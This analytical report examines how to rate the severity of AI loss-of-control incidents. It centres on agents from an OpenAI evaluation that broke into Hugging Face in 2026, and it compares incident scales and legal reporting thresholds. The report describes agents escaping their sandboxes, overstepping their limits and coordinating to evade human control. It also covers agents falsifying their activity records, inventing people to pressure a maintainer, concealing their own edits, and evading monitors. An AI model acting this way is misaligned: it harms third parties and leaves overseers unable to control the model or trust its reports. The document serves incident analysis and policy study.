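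Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its AI-assisted monitoring. It cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's own network, where agents had by then gained administrator access to a research cluster. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

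There had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

The independent inquiry has limits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the extent of the security breach, so the figures for what the intruding agents reached and took come from the two companies.

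### Rating the break-in

The ratings in this table are this report's own, based on what was known by the end of August 2026. INES and the aviation test were designed for other industries, so those ratings are analogies.

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| MIT harm scale | 2 (minor), for financial loss | Rebuilding servers and bringing in forensic specialists almost certainly cost more than $10,000, and no other kind of harm clearly rises above 1. |
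| OECD ladder | AI incident | The agents took private code and data, which harms property, but they killed nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. |
| INES, harm test | 0 | The break-in injured nobody and released nothing dangerous into the environment. |
| INES, defence-in-depth test | 3 | OpenAI's safeguards did not contain the agents, and another company had to stop them. |
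| Aviation's two questions | Serious incident | The agents could credibly have done great damage to Hugging Face, and few defences remained. |
| US cyber schema | 3 (high), narrowly | The attack prompted demands for answers from Congress and state attorneys general, which suggests a demonstrable effect on public confidence. |
| Apollo's degrees | Deviation | Hugging Face ended the intrusion within days, and nothing suggests a cost near $1.4 billion. |
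| METR, overreach | Below the top tier, among agents that subvert routine security | The agents broke out of their test environment and into another company, but METR's staff did not describe them resisting an active human investigation. |
| METR, deception | Below the top tier, and lower than for overreach | Some agents falsified parts of their own activity records, but the cases found were small tests aimed at an automated scorer. |

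Several of these ratings could easily change. Nobody has published the cost to Hugging Face, and a cost of more than $1 million would raise the MIT rating from 2 to 3. That rating might also rise if it included OpenAI's losses from delayed research. The Apollo rating is much less likely to change, because a cost of $10 million would score only 47 on the logarithmic scale, and bounded loss of control starts at 62.

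The OECD's monitor also labels the event an incident. The AI-generated explanation in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* describes Hugging Face as critical AI infrastructure. Even if a government agreed, the break-in would count as a serious incident on that ground only if it had caused serious and irreversible disruption. A government could still decide that the theft was a serious form of harm to property.

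The defence-in-depth rating assumes that the agents could have caused a disaster. If the worst possible outcome was data theft, the cap would be lower than 3. The rating also does not count OpenAI's system for monitoring models' written reasoning as a safeguard, because it was not running on this evaluation. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

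*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that, before the break-in, some security experts had thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would push politicians to act. By the analogy used here, the break-in rates Level 3, two levels below Three Mile Island, but Level 3 is the highest rating the defence-in-depth test allows.

For the aviation test, an accident might mean that the agents wiped Hugging Face's data or slipped harmful code into software that other people install. The harmful code was a credible risk because the agents changed a private code repository and opened a draft request to merge their change, although the request was closed without a merge or a release. The data survived partly because the agents had a habit of simulating destructive commands. Investigators should treat that habit much as they treat luck in aviation, because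 OpenAI had not built it as a safeguard and could not count on it next time.

The US rating depends partly on politics. Schneier writes that if the agents had come from a Chinese company, "this would be an international crisis". The schema takes harm to foreign relations into account, so the same 17,600 actions could then have been rated Level 4.

The rating also depends on when it is made. On 16 July, Hugging Face thought the attacker might be using an open model or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed. An official would reasonably have assumed that a person was directing the model, and the American definition of a control incident excludes such attacks. Four days later, the same event clearly met that definition, although the agents had done nothing more at Hugging Face.

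### Two other cases from the same summer

On 6 August, IST published its own rating, which covered the Hugging Face break-in and two other cases together. Those two cases came from Anthropic and from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

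The three models behaved differently as signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Its reasoning noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation.
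- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the test.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the start of each run, since the models had false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going in all four runs after recognising where it really was. A later search of 481 million transcripts brought the total to four incidents, all in tests from the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

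AISI's agents had internet access because AISI had deliberately given it to them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. (IST's commentary gives a total of 17, with 15 by Mythos 5.)

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert.

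About one in 12 of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. These rates are weak evidence of which company's models are safer, because AISI was running one difficult challenge with open internet access, while Anthropic searched a very large collection of runs for any in which a model had got online. The model with the worst record in AISI's test was also made by Anthropic.

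### Does Level 2 fit?

IST placed all three cases at Level 2, "medium", on its scale for loss of control because the incidents had appeared in deployment as well as in testing, and all pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

IST's criteria distinguish controlled tests from real use but don't cover tests that go out of control. All three cases began in tests with safeguards switched off, which supports Level 1, the level for controlled tests. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage, and AISI said the versions it tested were not commercially available. But a test that reaches 41 of another company's servers is not well controlled. IST seems to have chosen the level by where the effects occurred, which is sensible, although "deployment" is an odd term for this.

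The same reasoning suggests Level 3 rather than Level 2. If the three cases count as incidents in real use, they also look like "several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern", which is a criterion for Level 3. The pattern IST describes is that every case had some safety filters off, no real-time monitoring and a route to the internet.

The number of indicators also matters. Two in one case suggest Level 3, and three suggest Level 4. IST's own count for each case gives these results.

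| Case | Indicators that IST found | Level that the count suggests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation | 3 |
| Anthropic | Unauthorised resource acquisition | 2 |
| AISI | Unauthorised resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4, if one criterion is enough |

Only the Anthropic case clearly fits the published rating. The AISI case would not qualify for Level 4 if it had to meet all of the first four criteria, because it was not widespread and did no measurable harm. IST called it the most concerning of the three cases, though it would rank last on a scale of harm.

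Later evidence adds two indicators to the Hugging Face case, bringing the total to four and making Level 2 even harder to defend. Hundreds of agents used the message board to work together to get round human control, which IST counts as manipulation. OpenAI had revealed the collaboration only the day before IST published, and IST listed it as an open question. Three weeks later, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained falsified records of what the agent had done. That looks like deception, even though the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than a person.

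IST said that the incidents themselves map to Level 2, but by the wording of its own criteria, Level 3 fits the break-in at Hugging Face better. IST's choice of "medium" may well be right as a warning level for the general situation, because three cases in deliberately permissive tests are weak evidence about the millions of agents in ordinary use.

### The dispute over OpenAI's "critical" threshold

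OpenAI has its own scale, which rates a model's capabilities rather than the severity of an event. Its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary safety policy, has two risk levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.6 as High for cybersecurity. Under the policy, if a model reaches Critical, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help. It can also reach Critical by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

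Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. They had worked by themselves over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the internal model seemed to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. OpenAI did not answer the question but said it was conducting a thorough review.

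Johnson also noted that OpenAI could argue otherwise, because "all severity levels" might require flaws more serious than the ones the agents used, such as those that give control over an operating system's core. The word "many" is another obstacle, since the agents' main successes were against Hugging Face and OpenAI itself.

The second route looks closer to what happened. Nobody had even given the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face, and no person guided them. It is debatable whether Hugging Face was well defended, because the agents started with passwords that users had left exposed on the internet. The policy also refers to what a model can do, whereas about 700 agents carried out this attack. Wijk and colleagues thought the group had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. If the threshold applies to one agent at a time, the break-in does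 not prove that either model crossed it, but a company that can run tens of thousands of copies at once has little reason to assess them individually.

A related argument concerned the safeguards that High already required. In February 2026, critics had accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misaligned behaviour that its policy called for. OpenAI replied that these applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Johnson argued that OpenAI could no longer use this defence after agents had spent days attacking Hugging Face.

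OpenAI said on 28 July that it would take the matter to its safety committees after finishing its review. In its account of 26 August, it wrote that its forthcoming Astra-class models "may have cyber-critical capabilities", but it gave no such rating to the model that had led the break-in. OpenAI had already stopped all training and use of that model and its derivatives on 25 July, which was much of what a Critical rating would have required.

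## Why control failures resist a single magnitude

It is easy to give the break-in at Hugging Face a magnitude. Raters can count something about it and take the logarithm to base 10:

M = log₁₀ N

N depends on what is counted. The attack involved about 17,600 actions, which gives a magnitude of 4.2. About 700 agents took part, which gives 2.8. As far as anyone has reported, they breached fewer than ten organisations, which gives less than 1. All three magnitudes are correctly calculated, but the highest and lowest differ by more than three units, a factor of over 1,000.

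### No agreed quantity

The choice of unit matters because it can reverse the order of two incidents on the scale. In one case that Anthropic disclosed after the break-in, a single run of Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which then ran on 15 real systems.

| What raters count | Break-in at Hugging Face | Malicious package |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that took part | About 700 (2.8) | 1 (0) |
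| Systems that ran the agents' code | 41 (1.6) | 15 (1.2) |
| Organisations breached | Fewer than 10 (under 1) | Between 1 and 15 (0 to 1.2) |

The break-in is hundreds of times as large as the package incident when counting agents, but the package incident is larger when counting organisations if its 15 systems belonged to ten or more of them.

A count of actions also depends on how the rater defines an action. A script that tries 1,000 passwords could count as one action or 1,000, which changes the magnitude by three units. Most of the 17,600 actions failed. If a tenth of them succeeded, a rater who counted only successes would get a magnitude of 3.2.

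Richter's choice of quantity was arbitrary too, but it mattered little because the properties of an earthquake mostly grow together. A larger break in the rock usually means more slip, more energy and a bigger swing of the seismograph needle, so ranking by any of these puts most earthquakes in about the same order. The properties of AI incidents may not grow together in this way, because one agent with the right password can reach more systems than 700 agents without it.

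Nobody seems to have tested, on a large number of incidents, whether the counts of agents, actions and systems involved in control failures rise together. Researchers could check this if companies published those counts for a few hundred failures. If the counts do rise together, an agreed convention would be enough to define a single magnitude, as it was for Richter's earthquake scale.

The number of agents multiplied by the number of servers doesn't correspond to anything, so it can't serve as a magnitude. For the break-in, 700 agents times 41 servers is 28,700, or a magnitude of 4.5, but one agent on 28,700 servers would get the same 4.5. Seismologists can multiply area, slip and rigidity because the product, seismic moment, is a physical quantity that determines how strong an earthquake's slowest waves are.

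### Luck and the target

Harm is a poor guide to how badly control failed, although it is the most natural thing to measure because it is what people want to prevent. In AISI's test, according to Scientific American, the agent that tried to get malicious code into an open-source project first researched the project's maintainers. When someone challenged it, it considered coming back under a new identity. If a volunteer had accepted the code instead of rejecting it, the agent's conduct up to that point would have been the same, but the code could have reached everyone who installed the software.

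The harm a control failure causes depends as much on the target as on luck. An agent that wipes the first disk it finds does no damage on a spare test machine but could kill people in a hospital.

However, the target is only partly a matter of chance. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that the potential for harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of its setting. The operator usually decides both. A company that lets an unreliable agent into a payment system has made a worse mistake than one that confines it to a toy website, even if nothing goes wrong at either. Raters could therefore score the access an agent had when control failed, without waiting to see how much harm followed.

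The AI Incident Database does part of this. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that its editors accept "near harm" as well as harm, meaning events that would have done harm if something in the surroundings had not prevented it. One entry covers Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. This rule determines only which events enter the database, but rating their severity requires deciding which parts of the surroundings to imagine differently. It is easy to picture the maintainer accepting the code, but much harder to estimate how many people would have installed it before anyone noticed.

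Luck also evens out over many events, so the total harm from 1,000 escapes would be good evidence of how dangerous escapes are, even though the harm from any one escape is not.

### The same act by a more capable model

Suppose two agents each guess a weak password and log in to a server that their operators had declared off limits. One is not capable of going further. The other could find unknown flaws in the server's software and take over the rest of the network, but its operator happens to shut it down first. Both did the same thing, but most people would find the second case more alarming. IST had a similar concern about the incidents of summer 2026, and asked whether the leading companies had all crossed the same capability threshold.

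Including capability in the magnitude would require measuring it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that models' capabilities were becoming harder to measure, and that some outside testers were getting far less time to study the models. A rating that rose with capability would also make years harder to compare. The same incident, such as a guessed password, might be rated 2 in one year and 4 two years later, so a graph of the ratings would show incidents getting worse when only the models had changed.

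It seems better to leave capability out of the magnitude. Seismologists don't raise an earthquake's magnitude just because the fault could produce a bigger one. They show that potential on a hazard map, and the equivalent for AI is a warning level. The incident report can still name the model. If the act itself took skill, raters can judge it against a fixed standard, as METR does when it asks how hard the same thing would have been for a person.

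Stix and colleagues took a similar approach to preparing for loss of control. They focused on the setting in which a system works, the resources it can reach and the actions it has permission to take, because people can inspect these, while researchers understand little about how models' capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. A company could usually list all three within a day of an incident. But a magnitude based on them would omit the model's capabilities, which an official would need to know about when deciding whether to halt the model.

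### Mistakes and evasions

An operator tells an agent not to change a live database, and the agent deletes a table in it. The database's log would look the same whether the agent had mistaken the live database for a test copy or had known the difference and deleted the table because that was the quickest way to finish the job.

Experts have disagreed in much the same way about the events of 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that AI safety researchers have mostly seen a crisis of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, while security practitioners have mostly seen companies that neglected basic precautions. An Infosecurity Magazine opinion piece, *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, takes the second view, arguing that the models simply "pursued the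 objectives they had been given". If that view is right, the break-in was mainly a failure of OpenAI's test environment. If the alignment researchers are right, it is also evidence about how similar models will behave elsewhere.

Raters can avoid much of this dispute by rating conduct and ignoring intention, an approach the American definition of a control incident already takes. There is also a good argument that intention matters less than people think. Stix and colleagues name two possible triggers for loss of control, misalignment and "pure" malfunction, and point out that malfunctions could happen even if someone solved alignment. A hospital that loses its records suffers the same harm whether the agent misunderstood or intended the loss.

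Intention matters more when people try to prevent the next incident. A clearer instruction will probably correct an agent that misread the last one, but an agent that deliberately evaded an instruction may evade the new one too. AISI's primer accordingly lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies separately among the things monitoring should detect.

Investigators can often tell these explanations apart by reading what the agent wrote while it worked. At Hugging Face, many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, so misreading does not plausibly explain their behavior. An incident report could therefore state the likely explanation and the investigators' confidence in it separately from the magnitude.

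### Events that nobody sees

That evidence is getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when testers ask them to. When testers told them to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the technical report behind these findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the changes came faster than they had anticipated.

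Raters need monitoring both to learn that an incident happened and to find out what it was. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews, counts investigation after an incident as part of oversight, along with audits before release and monitoring during use. If an agent leaves no readable reasoning, an incident could go unrated, or get a low rating because nobody can establish how far the agent went.

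The missing events are also likely to be the most severe ones, because the agents able to do the most damage may also be the best at hiding it. Seismometers, by contrast, miss small earthquakes but not large ones.

Suppose that 1,000 minor control failures, 100 moderate ones and ten severe ones happen in a year. Monitors catch 50 per cent of the minor failures, 20 per cent of the moderate ones and 5 per cent of the severe ones. The records would contain 500 minor failures, 20 moderate ones and, on average, half a severe one. An analyst who assumed that the 25-fold drop from minor to moderate failures continued at the next level would predict fewer than one severe failure a year instead of ten.

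Kapoor and Narayanan offer some reassurance by pointing out that the behaviour of "rogue" agents became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and "incompetent at hiding their traces". An agent also has to use computers and networks, which leave traces of their own. AISI discovered its own incident because general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, according to Scientific American, so the discovery did not depend on the agent's reasoning.

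This is fairly good evidence that people can detect clumsy agents, but much weaker evidence that no skilful ones exist, because it could not include incidents that nobody noticed. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* likewise lists detection and early warning among the main challenges.

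Companies could at least measure how many control failures they miss by staging failures of different severity, as METR's researcher did inside Anthropic, and counting how many their monitors catch. Analysts could use the results to correct the totals at each severity level, as long as the staged failures were about as well hidden as the real ones. That is hard to ensure when models are getting better at concealment.

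### Where one incident ends

On 9 September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* counted three major incidents in which AI agents had escaped their sandboxes. Seventeen days later, Mills reported for Axios that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

Both counts could be right. Techdirt counted major escapes that the public knew about. Mills's sources counted both successful and failed attempts to bypass guardrails, and said that many of the episodes had not yet become public.

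On a logarithmic scale, an event's magnitude also depends on how people divide it into incidents. The break-in has a magnitude of 4.2 if it counts as one incident, but if each agent's part counts separately, it becomes 700 incidents with an average of 25 actions each, or a magnitude of about 1.4. The 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's ten test runs could likewise be one incident of magnitude 1.3, ten of about 0.3 or 19 of magnitude 0.

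For years, editors of the AI Incident Database have dealt with some cases that have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Paeth and colleagues could not tell exactly when the tax authority introduced the faulty parts of its system, or when the harm to families stopped, because many children went into foster care. Other failures happen many times, as when a translation program makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of users.

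The editors proposed calling a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes as a known incident, does similar harm and involves the same AI system. Grouping variants would probably reduce the tens of thousands of episodes to a much shorter list.

Editors must know what caused the incidents before they can group them by cause. A large share of the 2026 episodes might be variants of one incident if the cause is a model's tendency to cheat rather than fail, but there could be hundreds of incidents if the cause is a specific flaw in a specific sandbox.

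A cruder rule would avoid this by counting everything one company's agents do during one test or one customer's task as one incident, with the number of runs stated beside it. This would sometimes split events that belong together, but two raters could apply the rule immediately and get the same answer.

### No cases at the top

The experts who designed INES could place Chernobyl at the top because it had already happened, but the highest levels of a scale for control failures would describe events that have never occurred. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance industry's capacity, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. This suggests that the top of the scale is far above anything insurers have paid for, but it doesn't show how far above.

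The political scientist Carpenter (2026) argues in the AI Frontiers article *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that people can estimate such losses in advance. Carpenter's example is the terrorism insurance programme that the US government set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It requires insurers to estimate each year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. Carpenter wants the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

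*Dark Speculation* (2025) quotes one of these questionnaires, which describes a bomb that spreads contamination and asks insurers to estimate property damage and lost business inside the affected zone. They must also estimate claims for injured workers, and may assume that every employee in the zone needs medical treatment but that nothing else has to be paid. Because every insurer uses the same scenario and assumptions, officials can add up the answers.

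A similar exercise for AI could provide concrete scenarios for the top levels, and raters could then judge which one a real event came closest to. But the insurers' task is easier, because a bomb has a location and a blast radius, and they know which buildings they cover nearby. An escaped agent can reach any badly protected computer on the internet. Whoever writes the scenario would have to decide which computers it reaches, and that decision would largely determine the loss.

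The exercise also assumes that the disaster happens, so it cannot show how likely one is. To learn that from minor control failures, analysts would have to assume that major ones develop from the same causes. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly sympathetic to this assumption. They hold what they call the continuity hypothesis, and think the incidents of 2026 support it because the misbehaviour became obvious long before it was very harmful.

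Yet they also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. If people who expect gradual change were surprised by the summer of 2026, a forecast based on the small incidents of earlier years deserves little trust. A scale can still have top levels without a reliable forecast, but they should be ranked categories, because nobody has grounds for claiming that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 2 to 3.

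### Four alternatives to a single magnitude

Raters can score control failures in at least four ways without finding one natural quantity to measure. These methods differ mainly in what raters have to agree on beforehand.

| Method | Can it rank any two incidents? | Can it rate a harmless escape? | What raters must agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile of several scores | No | Yes | Which scores to include |
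| Barriers remaining | Yes, with many ties | Yes | How much each safeguard is worth |
| Highest of several tests | Yes, with many ties | Yes, if one test covers control | Which levels on different tests are equally serious |
| Logarithm of estimated loss | Yes | Only by estimating harm that did not happen | What deaths and other harms are worth in money |

A profile of separate scores keeps the most information. It could list the number of agents, the systems they reached, the access they had and how much they concealed, and investigators could revise one score without changing the others. IST put the break-in, AISI's test and Anthropic's cases all at Level 2. A profile would have shown that the break-in involved far more agents and that the worst agent in AISI's test was more deceptive towards people.

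What a profile loses is the ability to say which incident was worse. That is clear only if one incident scores higher on everything. If the scores are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance of this for two random incidents is:

P = 1 ÷ 2ᵏ⁻¹

Here k is the number of scores. With two scores, half of all pairs have a clear order. With five, one pair in 16 does, and with 13 (the number of harms in MIT's tracker), one in 4,096 does. Real scores tend to rise together, so the true shares would be higher, but each additional score still makes a clear order less likely. Journalists would probably quote whichever score was highest.

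Counting the barriers that remained, as European aviation authorities do, gives a single rating that depends much less on luck. But the rating doesn't reflect the incident's size, so one agent and 700 agents that reach the same safeguard get the same rating.

A rating based on how many safeguards remain also depends on the company as much as on the agent. If one agent slips past the only safeguard at a careless company and another defeats four of the five at a careful one, the first incident gets the worse rating because nothing was left to stop the agent. That rating reflects the danger fairly, but anyone who used it to compare the two agents would draw the wrong conclusion. Concealment can also distort the rating, since raters may count a monitor as still working when an agent has quietly disabled it.

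INES takes the highest result from several tests, which produces one number without weights or averages. But this rule ignores the other results, so an incident that is serious in three ways gets the same rating as one that is serious in only one way.

Mistakes also tend to push the rating up. If each test has a one-in-ten chance of rating a trivial incident too high, independently of the others, the final rating will be too high 27 per cent of the time with three tests and 75 per cent with 13. The rule therefore works best with a few well-defined tests.

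Of the four, only the logarithm of an estimated loss has even steps. Analysts can add up the losses behind the ratings and compare AI incidents with floods or cyber attacks. Rough estimates are often good enough, as they are on Stix and colleagues' axis.

This method is weak because financial loss is a poor measure of lost control. According to Sellers, Anthropic's filing also disclosed a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. No agent had escaped, but the settlement was slightly above the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues set as the lower boundary of bounded loss of control. Raters would first have to decide whether an event was a control failure, and they couldn't use the size of the loss to do that.

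Raters must score an escape that does no harm by its expected loss instead of its actual loss. If they put the chance of $1 billion of damage between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss would be between $100,000 and $10 million, and the magnitude would be anywhere from 5 to 7.

Better data could narrow that range, but insurers still lack figures on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are (Allen 2026, *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*). GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers could offer AI coverage worth billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates on collecting incident data and modelling catastrophes. It discusses loss of control separately, along with biological weapons and the collapse of critical infrastructure, as extreme risks that will need special arrangements.

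## Who would rate incidents, and what a rating would trigger

No AI law in force appears to require a severity rating. Several do require companies to report incidents above a certain threshold, so lawmakers had to decide how much harm counts as serious. The break-in at Hugging Face was an early test of these thresholds, and it fell below the one in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

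### Serious incidents under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers incidents and malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague or undefined.

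The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the kind of harm. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 73*, a company normally has 15 days after learning of the incident, but only 10 if someone died and 2 if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. These deadlines mostly reflect urgency rather than severity, since a power failure gets a shorter deadline than a death. The company can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the AI system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

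These duties cover only "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring staff. They are not yet in force. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*).

A code of practice already covers the most capable general-purpose models. The developers who signed it, including OpenAI, promise to report to the EU's AI Office on a similar timetable, with an extra five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. These include cyber attacks and the theft or escape of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Developers must update an open case at least every four weeks and send a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it.

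The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the five-day category. OpenAI knew by 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a report would have been due by 25 July, although the attack had begun on 9 July. The five days start only when a company realises that its model is involved, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report.

The code barely covers near misses, because developers have to mention them only in reports on serious incidents. It also seems not to cover the German wiki incident. Hennis found that only one of the four results in the AI Act, harm to property, was even arguable. Hennis also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it.

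### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's law, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

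- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

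A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyber attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The two figures in the lawmakers' threshold for serious harm equate one casualty with $20 million. The MIT anchors for the lower boundary of "severe" harm equate a death with $1 million, one-twentieth as much.

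The definitions can also produce odd results. If a terrorist used a model's expert advice to make a chemical weapon that killed 40 people, the developer would, on a plain reading, have nothing to report, because fewer than 50 people died and nobody lost control of the model. But the developer would have to report an agent that escaped its control and broke one person's arm. On INES, 40 deaths from radiation would rate at least Level 6.

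Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and no published damage estimate is near $1 billion. The rule on deception comes closest to applying, but it would be hard to prove that the agents' falsified records, which were aimed at an automated scorer, raised the risk of a catastrophe. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

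OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, had written a broader bill that the governor vetoed. He now calls choosing the narrower law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

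The public might learn very little even about an incident above the threshold. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from January 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This protects trade secrets and may make companies more candid. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law, says California still has to decide how to triage information about incidents. Severity levels would help with triage, and the state could publish them without naming anyone.

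New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the act uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The 72 hours start once a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new state office, DIGIT, will receive the reports. The attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement team in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

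The break-in would probably fall below New York's line too. A faster deadline doesn't help with an incident that nobody has to report.

Lowering the threshold would require agreement on which incidents should count, which can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

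### Graded thresholds in European finance

Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow more detailed rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers failures of their computer systems. Gomez and colleagues list its main thresholds in their study of AI incident reporting:

| What the firm measures | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Customers affected | More than 10% of users, or 100,000 clients |
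| Duration | More than 24 hours |
| Geographic spread | Two or more EU countries |
| Financial impact | More than €100,000 |

Suppose a fault locks 120,000 of a bank's customers in Germany and Austria out of their accounts for 30 hours. The bank can see from its own records that the fault has crossed three of the thresholds, even if it needs weeks to calculate the cost. But to apply California's figures, a developer has to know how many people an incident hurt or how much property it destroyed, and either could take months to establish.

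DORA's financial threshold is also thousands of times lower than California's. Gomez and colleagues describe an AI-related breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. Such a breach would be fairly serious, but it would fall far below California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion.

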